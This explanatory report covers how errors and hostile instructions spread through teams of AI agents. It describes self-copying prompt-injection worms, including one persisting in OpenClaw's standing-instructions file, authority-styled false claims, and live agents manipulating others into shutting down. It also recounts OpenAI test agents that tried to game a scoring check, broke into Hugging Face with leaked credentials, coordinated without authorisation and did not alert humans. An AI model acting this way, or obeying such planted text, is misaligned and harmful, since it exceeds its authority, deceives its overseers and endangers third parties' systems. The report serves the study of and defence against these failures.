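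The results for natural errors differ partly because of what the agents could know. Jamshidi and colleagues asked every agent the same question about a well-known subject, so the second agent could often recognise a false claim from its training. Training doesn't teach a model supplier A's current warranty terms, so the analyst would have to open the website to check them, and nothing in the researcher's message gives it a reason to. Plausible errors are also harder to notice. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged 91% of explicit error messages but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

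Even a moderate chance of correcting errors makes a large difference over a long job. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a job of 100 steps. At each step, a job without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a job with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of jobs avoid permanent failure if agents never correct errors, compared with about 60% if agents have a 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step.

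## Do the team's structure and mix of models limit the damage?

A designer can decide which agents read whose work, how the team combines their answers and which models they run on. These choices determine how many real chances the team has to catch a mistake, though they cannot make agents notice every error.

### Who reviews whose work

In an early comparison, hierarchical systems lost the least performance when an agent was faulty. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where an agent at the top compares or reviews the others' work. It fell by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and by 23.7% in one-way chains.

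However, the researchers tested only two systems per structure, and the systems also differed in their prompts and number of agents. They also never put the fault at the top of a hierarchy. The faulty agent was a debater or a solver, while a sound judge or critic produced the final output. Claims planted at a hub spread much further than those planted at a worker, so a faulty orchestrator might have reversed the ranking.

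Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison, with 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. They gave each team the same computing budget as a single agent and tested four structures:

- **Independent:** agents work alone, and their outputs are simply joined together without any comparison.
- **Decentralised:** agents debate as equals.
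- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and cross-checks the results.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator does the same, but agents can also message one another.

The paper reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. The factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail even twice as many. The next table shows the factor beside the share of tasks that each structure failed.

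| Structure | Extra-work factor | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The last column comes from the average success rates. The ratio given in the paper, about 1.1 to 1.3, does not quite match those averages.

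Kim, Gu and colleagues also counted factual errors, using a separate checking procedure for each subject. Teams with the three structures in which agents check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. A team can therefore make fewer factual errors without completing more tasks. This may be partly because coordination takes extra turns. Centralised teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and hybrid teams took six times as many.

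The extra-work factor also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for the other features of each team, so it is a poor basis for choosing a structure. The type of job mattered more. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate enquiries. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

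### What gets lost in a merger

An orchestrator that combines several reports can also lose important information. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that prepares software for release. One agent passes on the name of a verified software package, and another names a different package. The agent that combines their work produces a valid, complete file, but with the wrong package in it.

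The researchers measured such losses by giving one agent a unique label, such as the name of a data source, and recording how far it travelled towards the final agent. With GPT-4.1 mini, the label got at least 96% of the way on average in teams with direct links between agents, 78% in branching teams and 50% where several branches came together. Across four small models, the team's structure explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far the label travelled.

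In teams with converging branches, each handoff was 1.6 to 5.0 times as likely to lose the label as a handoff in a chain. An agent in a chain has only one input to pass on, while an agent that merges several has to choose between them and may drop a requirement that appears in one but is missing from or contradicted by the others. Suppose the purchasing manager wants Danish keyboards, but only the researcher mentions this. The analyst's and writer's reports look complete without that detail, so the orchestrator may leave it out too.

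The experiment required the label to survive word for word, so it counted a harmless paraphrase as a loss. Mazumder and colleagues also wrote each task for a particular structure instead of running the same task in all of them, so differences between tasks may explain part of the result. In the scaling study, centralised teams left out established facts less often than single agents did. Their orchestrators worked with subagents over several rounds and could ask again, which may explain the difference.

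The team's structure had little effect on how far false beliefs spread, making a significant difference for only one of the four models. A planted falsehood influenced 18% to 40% of later responses, depending on the model. A designer could protect requirements by sending the manager's original list directly to the agent that makes the final decision, but that agent could still believe a false price.

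### When a vote helps

The independent teams in the scaling study never compared their answers, so their poor results are not evidence against voting. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

The vote is therefore right 94% of the time. Suppose a shared problem, such as a misleading page that all five read, makes them all fail in 10% of cases. For each agent still to be right 80% of the time overall, it must be right in 0.8/0.9, or 88.9%, of the other cases. The majority is then right in 98.8% of those cases, or 0.9 × 0.988 = 89% overall. Adding more agents brings the 98.8% closer to 100%, but the total can't exceed 90%.

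*Odds Law* (2026) generalises this result. It proves that as a group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below 50%. Shared circumstances that leave accuracy above 50% only slow the improvement from adding members.

Shared failures also make a unanimous vote less reliable. If errors are independent, all five agents are wrong together in only 0.03% of cases, and about one unanimous answer in a thousand is wrong. With the shared failures, one unanimous answer in six is wrong.

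The agents also have to do the same job from separate evidence. Five analysts given the same misread price would agree on the wrong supplier. The team would be more likely to catch the mistake if five researchers each read supplier A's terms, unless they all misread the page the same way.

### How alike do models err?

Copies of one model often behave almost identically. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in a shared codebase) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The matching names were not errors, but acting alike can cause trouble. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they all flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million.

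Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how correlated errors affect voting. They asked 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Their statistical model divides each agent's judgement into a part it shares with the other agents and a part of its own. A correlation of 1 means only the shared part matters.

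When the researchers ran the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote among three runs was hardly better than a single run. Between open-weight models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. If each agent is right 80% of the time, even an infinitely large majority would then be wrong in

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.2) / √0.6) = 14%

of cases, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A single agent is wrong in 20%, so unlimited voting would remove less than a third of the errors. The benefit varies greatly with the choice of models. Across most of the correlations that Li and Hai measured, between 21% and 90% of the errors would remain.

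Other studies have found the same problem with different tasks and measures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other. By the formula for effective voters introduced earlier, the nine counted as only 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters. On one set of questions, their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time, while unanimous answers from independent judges would have been right almost always. On all three sets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. However, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with them.

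Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

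In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predicted stock movements. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent predictions, and the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters. The effect may be weaker in other tasks, because unexpected news can make every sensible prediction about stocks wrong at once.

### Choosing the mix and the voting rule

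Mixing models usually makes a team's errors less alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), 30 debating agents that shared one model counted as 1.1 to 1.8 independent agents, depending on the questions. Mixed teams of 30 still counted as only 1.3 to 2.3.

A mixed team can also be less accurate if it includes weaker models. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right in 0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 87%, of cases, so the team would do better to follow its best member.

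Experiments have found similar losses. In six of eight comparisons in *The Cost of Consensus*, a team mixing two models did worse than a team using only the better one. One Qwen and Llama team solved 34% of a set of maths problems by debating, compared with 59% for Qwen alone. The exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents, which solved 62%, although the two models' own teams solved 39% and 21%. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. Mixed teams may also find it harder to work together. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored an average of 3.3 points lower on coordination, although they usually did better on tasks that needed no coordination.

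It therefore makes sense to choose models by testing them on the job itself and recording how often each fails and how often they fail together. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams chosen this way did better than teams chosen on individual quality alone. Picking models from different companies is a less reliable shortcut. After accounting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on the cases that should be rejected.

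The team can also change how many votes it requires. If a wrong order would cost the firm much more than a missed bargain, the orchestrator might require four approvals out of five instead of three. In Li and Hai's tests, setting the threshold according to the cost of each kind of mistake reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for shared errors, which requires measuring how the models' errors overlap, brought the reduction to 16%.

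### Agreement among traitors

A vote works only if everyone accepts the same count. In a team without a trusted hub, a hostile agent could tell one colleague that it supports supplier B and another that it supports supplier C. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines this difficulty. A commander sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

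With three members and one traitor, this is impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the second lieutenant reports having been told to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and the second lieutenant is lying.
- The commander is a traitor who gave each lieutenant a different order, and the second lieutenant is telling the truth.

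The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. In the first case it must attack, because the commander is loyal, so it must also attack in the second. But by the same reasoning, the other loyal lieutenant in the second case must obey its own order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, and further messages don't help because a traitor can keep lying.

A fourth member solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order it received, then follows the majority of the three orders it knows about. If the commander is loyal, at least two of those three orders are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

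In general, a group with *m* traitors needs at least 3*m* + 1 members, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. An honest majority is not enough, because traitors can tell different members different things. Nine members, for example, cannot withstand three traitors. If they could, three generals could each play the parts of three members and so withstand one traitor among them, which is impossible.

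Signatures that nobody can forge (explained in a later section) remove this limit. A lieutenant who receives a signed order to attack can't pass it on as an order to retreat. If a commander signs both orders, the lieutenants have proof of treachery once they compare them, and can then follow a rule set in advance, such as retreating. If every message is signed and loyal members can reach one another in time, they can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

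The agents can still agree on a bad order. If the researcher honestly but wrongly reports that supplier A's price includes three years of warranty, the method ensures that every loyal agent accepts the same mistake. A team of four can also withstand only one traitor. If all four agents run on the same model and read supplier C's website, the hidden instruction could turn them all into traitors at once.

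### Byzantine tests with language models

Language models often fail to agree even when there are no traitors. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen3 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds, and larger groups did worse. An ordinary program could have finished almost immediately by having every agent choose the lowest number.

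Merely mentioning that traitors might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding real traitors made agreement even rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time rather than accepting a bad number.

Ordinary code around the agents can help. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model. In one test with two traitors, well within the theoretical limit, the honest agents agreed in only one of ten runs. With a filter that removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before each agent saw the rest, all ten runs succeeded. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of traitors. But these traitors were pushing towards the extremes, which the filter removes. A traitor whose numbers stayed within the honest agents' range could get past it.

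In both experiments, each traitor had to send everyone the same message, so the tests left out the deception that makes 3*m* + 1 members necessary. The failures instead reflect how poorly these small models follow a procedure. A team that needs a guarantee should run the agreement method in ordinary code and use the models only to propose and assess answers.

A filter for numbers can't sort written answers from lowest to highest, so researchers have tried having agents score them. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), some agents write answers while others independently score them. This avoids relying on a leader that could delay the team if hostile. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent scores its colleagues' answers, discards a few of those it rates below its own, and then revises its answer using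 the rest.

The test of this method used 30 common-sense questions and seven agents: four running on GPT-5, two on the weaker GPT-4o, and a hostile one that always claimed to be completely confident. In a mesh, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14% with an earlier method that relied on agents' stated confidence, but stayed at 69.5% with the new one. The filter kept the hostile agent from lowering accuracy but did not make the average agent more accurate. It also depends on the agents' ability to recognise a bad answer, so a mistake that looks right to all of them would pass.

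## How do hostile instructions pass from agent to agent?

A hostile instruction can spread through a team of agents in the same way as an honest mistake, such as a misread price. But an attacker can write the instruction so that agents act on it and pass it on, while a mistake has that effect only by accident.

In the purchasing team, the researcher read the hidden line on supplier C's website, acted on it and repeated it in its summary, so the attacker reached the orchestrator by controlling a single web page. (Altering a message in transit requires access to the channel instead, which a later section covers.)

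Unlike that line to the orchestrator, a self-copying instruction also contains an order for each agent to include the whole text in its own output. Every agent that obeys passes both the attacker's request and the copying order to the next, so the text can reach agents that never read anything from outside the team.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), an experiment called Morris II showed that text can spread in a similar way through applications built on language models, in that case email assistants. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) then tested the idea in a team of agents.

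The planted text contained instructions for each agent to abandon its original task and pass the text on. It also included separate jobs for agents with different tools, and a space where agents could add information along the way. An attacker could therefore combine abilities that no single agent had. One agent could read the planted document, a second could look up private records, and a third could send them out of the company.

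To find out how much the copying mattered, Lee and Tiwari compared this text with a version that only told the first agent what to say to the second. They tested both on chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. When every agent could read the whole conversation, the self-copying version usually did better. Its success rate was about 14% higher for GPT-4o and three times as high for GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft, where the version without copying did slightly better in longer chains, probably because agents had trouble reproducing the text while doing a complicated job.

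When agents could read only part of the earlier conversation, hostile instructions that didn't tell agents to copy them rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions still worked, but about 20% less often than when agents could read the whole conversation, because any agent that failed to pass them on could stop the spread. For example, if each of four handoffs works 80% of the time, the instructions reach the fifth agent in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴).

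The attack succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. Among failed attacks that used copying, GPT-4o ignored the planted text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 9%. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing or made an error, so its mistakes gave it some protection. A more capable model may be better at detecting an attack, but it also carries out the attacker's instructions more accurately when it fails to detect one.

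Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents talked in random pairs. The planted text started with one agent and reached all 10 residents of a small town in an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 50 residents of a larger one in about 11. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, so the planted text was written to score high for importance. When it wasn't written this way, it soon stopped spreading.

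As a defence, the researchers labelled each agent's messages so that other agents could tell them apart from the user's. The labels did little on their own but worked well when combined with other defences.

### What resistance costs

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested whether defences also make agents less cooperative. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory, and after they had started work, one of them received a message designed to make the team cause an explosion. With no defence, 23% of runs ended in an explosion. The agents mostly passed on the instruction in their own words, so a filter that looked for exact copies would have missed much of the spread.

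The researchers tried two kinds of defence. Safety instructions told agents to beware of suspicious messages. "Vaccines" gave agents false memories of safely handling a malicious request on an unrelated subject. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread, for instance by warning other agents.

In a separate test, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless requests to see whether they still cooperated. The table shows averages for five OpenAI models from 2024.

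| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented many of the explosions but made agents refuse many more harmless requests. With active instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but it accepted only 16.7% of them, down from 91.7%. A purchasing team this cautious might reject a genuine last-minute change to the laptop order.

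On average, the vaccines didn't make agents less willing to accept unusual but harmless requests, so the "tax" in the paper's title applies to only one of the two kinds of defence. A concrete example may have helped agents distinguish a dangerous request from a merely unusual one. But the results don't show which defence is safest, because most differences between them are within the margin of error. The study also used simple attacks, and accepting unusual requests is only a rough measure of how well a team works together.

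### A worm in widely used software

Later models can still fall for such attacks. OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal AI agent with access to its owner's files, programs and messaging accounts. In April 2026, it had more than 40,000 active installations. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-copying instruction on an unmodified version of OpenClaw. The test ran on an isolated network, so it did not attack OpenClaw's users.

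The worm exploited a file of standing instructions that OpenClaw loads whenever an agent starts. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the planted text in this file, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and passed the text on to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5, with DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super in between. The study did not test any Claude or GPT models.

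The success rate also depended on the route. The attack succeeded in 82% of trials when an infected agent recommended an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, compared with 55% when it sent the instruction directly and 51% when it shared a web page. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, which for DeepSeek went from 54% on the first attempt to 78% within three.

Some agents passed on the hostile instructions without doing the attacker's main task. Kimi did the task in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%. A safeguard that blocks only the harmful action can therefore fail to stop the agent from spreading the instructions.

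Zhang and colleagues then followed the worm through chains of up to five handoffs. It got through an average of 4.8 handoffs when it spread through add-ons and 4.1 when it spread through web pages, because every agent received the same file or page. When each agent had to write the instruction out again, the average fell to 3.0. The wording became vaguer, and a coordinator's directive could turn into a colleague's suggestion.

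To estimate how a worm might spread among all OpenClaw agents, the researchers assumed that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. Even Kimi's 40% success rate would then produce 5 × 0.4 = 2 new infections for each existing one. They estimated that if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% of agents would still be infected in the long run, depending on which language model they ran. But nobody has measured how many new agents an OpenClaw agent meets, and one that rarely meets new agents would spread the worm much less.

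OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. Hardly any of the public configurations that the researchers examined had such protections switched on.

### False claims that sound official

An attacker can sometimes change what agents do, such as where they download data from, by making a false claim instead of giving an order. Xie and colleagues found that false claims inserted as plain messages rarely reached a team's final output, but those presented as company policy or an urgent security fix reached it far more often.

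The bare claim reached fewer than one in eight final outputs in every setting except MetaGPT on tasks with strict rules. The next table shows the share of final outputs that the same claim reached when it sounded official. Each range covers three kinds of task, with 60 runs of each.

| Framework | Topology | Presented as company policy | Presented as a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 85–97% | 100% |
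| MetaGPT | Chain | 98–100% | 77–97% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 95–100% | 98–100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 100% | 98–100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 98–100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 32–52% | 33–47% |

The new wording made the claim look like something the agents had no authority to question or no time to check, but contained no evidence for it. In the purchasing team, the orchestrator might well look into the message "Supplier C is cheapest" but obey "Company policy requires supplier C."

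CrewAI was much more resistant than LangGraph even though both connect their agents in a star, so the shape of the team can't explain the gap. The cause may be how each framework's hub chooses and combines the workers' messages, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers inserted every claim at the start of the job, when it had the most time to spread, so a claim that arrives later might do less damage.

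### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

A common explanation for these attacks is that developers train models to be wary of people but not of other agents. The most striking evidence comes from *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier would run a command that installed malicious software. The command came from the user, from a hidden passage in a document, or from another agent that had read such a document.

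The researchers tried six prompts, with up to three runs each, and counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the command even once. The last column of the table instead counts each combination of model and prompt separately.

| Source of the command | Vulnerable models (of 18) | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 | about 74% |
| Document | 15 | about 58% |
| Another agent | 18 | about 82% |

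Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 never ran the command when they found it in a document, but all three ran it when another agent requested it. Claude Opus 4 obeyed the user with two of the six prompts and obeyed another agent with five. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety standards to requests from other agents.

The pattern is less consistent across the other models. GPT-4o obeyed both the user and another agent with four of the six prompts. Llama 3.3 obeyed the user with all six but obeyed another agent with five.

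More importantly, the message was not the same in each case. The user's and document's versions surrounded the command with odd spelling, capital letters and demands to act immediately, which can alert a model to an attack. The other agent passed on the command alone. The receiving agent had also been told that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so the agent sending the command was closer to a manager than an equal.

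The agent's tools also mattered. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking network connections, all three still ran the malicious command when it came from the user or a document, but none did when it came from another agent. If these models simply trusted other agents more than people, the result should have been the reverse.

Other experiments also suggest that models don't automatically favour their peers. Batra and colleagues showed three small models another agent's response, labelled as the model's own earlier response. The new label alone multiplied the odds in favour of the response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7. The models therefore gave an argument less weight when it came from a peer than when it was labelled as their own, though accepting an argument is different from obeying a request.

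Apparent authority may be a better explanation. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents complied more often with unsafe requests from agents of higher status. Some of the requests were mild, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the result may not apply to requests to install malicious software.

An agent can also trust an answer because of the name attached to it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested how orchestrators respond to the identity displayed beside a subagent's answer. The orchestrators acted on a risky answer in 72.0% of cases on average, even when another subagent contradicted it. Hiding the identities was the most consistent defence. Certifying them made things worse, because it made the label on the risky answer more credible.

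However, *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on requests planted in their messages at similar rates regardless of the sender. A fair test of the training explanation would change only whether the sender was a person or an agent, and keep the text, the tools and the receiver's instructions the same.

Subagents have to follow the orchestrator, so training them to distrust other agents in general would not solve the problem. The purchasing firm could instead ignore any supplier approval from the researcher.

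### Two weeks with live agents

The first section mentioned two live agents that rejected an attempt to manipulate them. They were part of an experiment with six OpenClaw agents, described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents and the researchers who tested them communicated mainly through the chat service Discord.

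In one case, a researcher persuaded a Kimi agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, then added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways. When someone reminded Ash to check the date, it followed the new rules and tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

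Shapira and colleagues document that Ash then shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. They do not report that Jarvis followed the rules. A link is convenient for spreading instructions because the attacker can change the text behind it without changing the link.

In a follow-up after the two weeks, a researcher pretended to be Ash's owner and reported a fictional emergency in which a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because of an unrelated account suspension.

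Agents also refused to spread attacks. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update containing hidden instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised that they would make other agents leak information, and refused to publish the update. It also rejected the same kind of attack when the researcher put the instructions in an image.

In another case, a researcher separately asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later told them to check their email and deal with any replies, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that the researcher had asked them both to do the same thing and warned Mira that it looked like an attempt to learn about their systems. Mira agreed to stop complying with such requests.

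These cases show that agents can spread hostile instructions and can also warn one another. We can't infer how often either happens, because the researchers chose their attacks as they went along and did not repeat them systematically. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The comparison between Kimi and Claude is also unreliable, because the two groups of agents faced different attacks.

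A team that encourages warnings gives attackers another way to influence it. Doug's warning was sensible and Ash's was false, but both were urgent messages from an agent the recipients knew. Mira could compare Doug's warning with its own record of the researcher's requests. The people who received Ash's email had no such record, and several wrote to the researcher within minutes asking about the email.

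## Can agents lead one another into harmful conduct without an attacker?

The attacks in the last section all began with someone who wanted to do harm. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking a test, although nobody had told them to or planted an instruction for them to find. Most joined after reading other agents' messages.

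The two main accounts are METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, including their private reasoning.

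### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Of the agents that later took part in the break-in, about 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's customers' agents because the company wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

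Some of the tasks were impossible. On July 8, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a shared message board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon found a shortcut to the flags. But some of them had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag counts only if the agent got it by using the intended weakness, and they warned the others that the shortcut would fail. This was true of the published test but not of OpenAI's version, which checked only the flag. The agents could have passed by submitting what they had, but they spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

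This mistake spread like the error cascades in earlier sections. The agent that started the board handed its notes, including the false belief about scoring, to a newcomer with a larger budget. The newcomer built on that belief and became one of the board's main organisers. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments from this organiser, directly or through others. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares the process to cultural transmission, because later agents accepted their predecessor's misunderstanding along with its discoveries.

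The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, as agents hoped to find records there that would show how the scoring worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent extracted private data from a Hugging Face server, and another did the same and shared the method. The share of the board's agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in total. The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at once for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

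### Why did so many agents join?

METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
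| To explore whatever they might find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work, or the group had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help their peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were trying to pass the test, a goal they already had. Only about a fifth mentioned helping their peers, but that figure probably understates the influence of other agents, because the idea that Hugging Face could help had come from the board. The counts are also rough, because METR did not check the classifications in detail and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to do the analysis. METR warns that the summaries may be too charitable.

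The influence is clearer in individual cases. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after concluding that this would be unauthorised. According to OpenAI, a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The agent that posted it had no authority to approve an attack.

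Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. One still had most of its budget left when others urged it to end its run early so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. It believed that the scorer would disqualify it for having seen its flag through the shortcut, so it reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. The false belief about scoring made agents more willing to take risks for the group.

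Agents could also restrain one another. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first dropped the idea. A few agents saw what was happening on the board and refused to take part, but none of them alerted a human. METR's search found at most six that considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

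#### Training to work with other agents

OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents, which communicate through an official tool. This training may have made the agents on the board too willing to act on one another's requests. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which agents that lacked the official tool had improvised other ways to communicate. The more serious cases became much more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI believes the habit began as a side effect of training agents to collaborate.

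The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a similar model that never had this training. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. This suggests the problem isn't unique to OpenAI's methods. However, Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too, so the second case doesn't settle whether such training is the cause. Anderson would find a side effect of subagent training less worrying than a general strategy models had learned for getting higher rewards. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

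#### Who found the board

The agents on the board were not a typical sample. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board if they were allowed to reason for longer. Most agents with a solvable task had no reason to go looking for another way to pass.

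Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Such agents may have been easier to influence, because their peers' conduct helped to justify what they were already doing. This might also explain why none of them reported the others.

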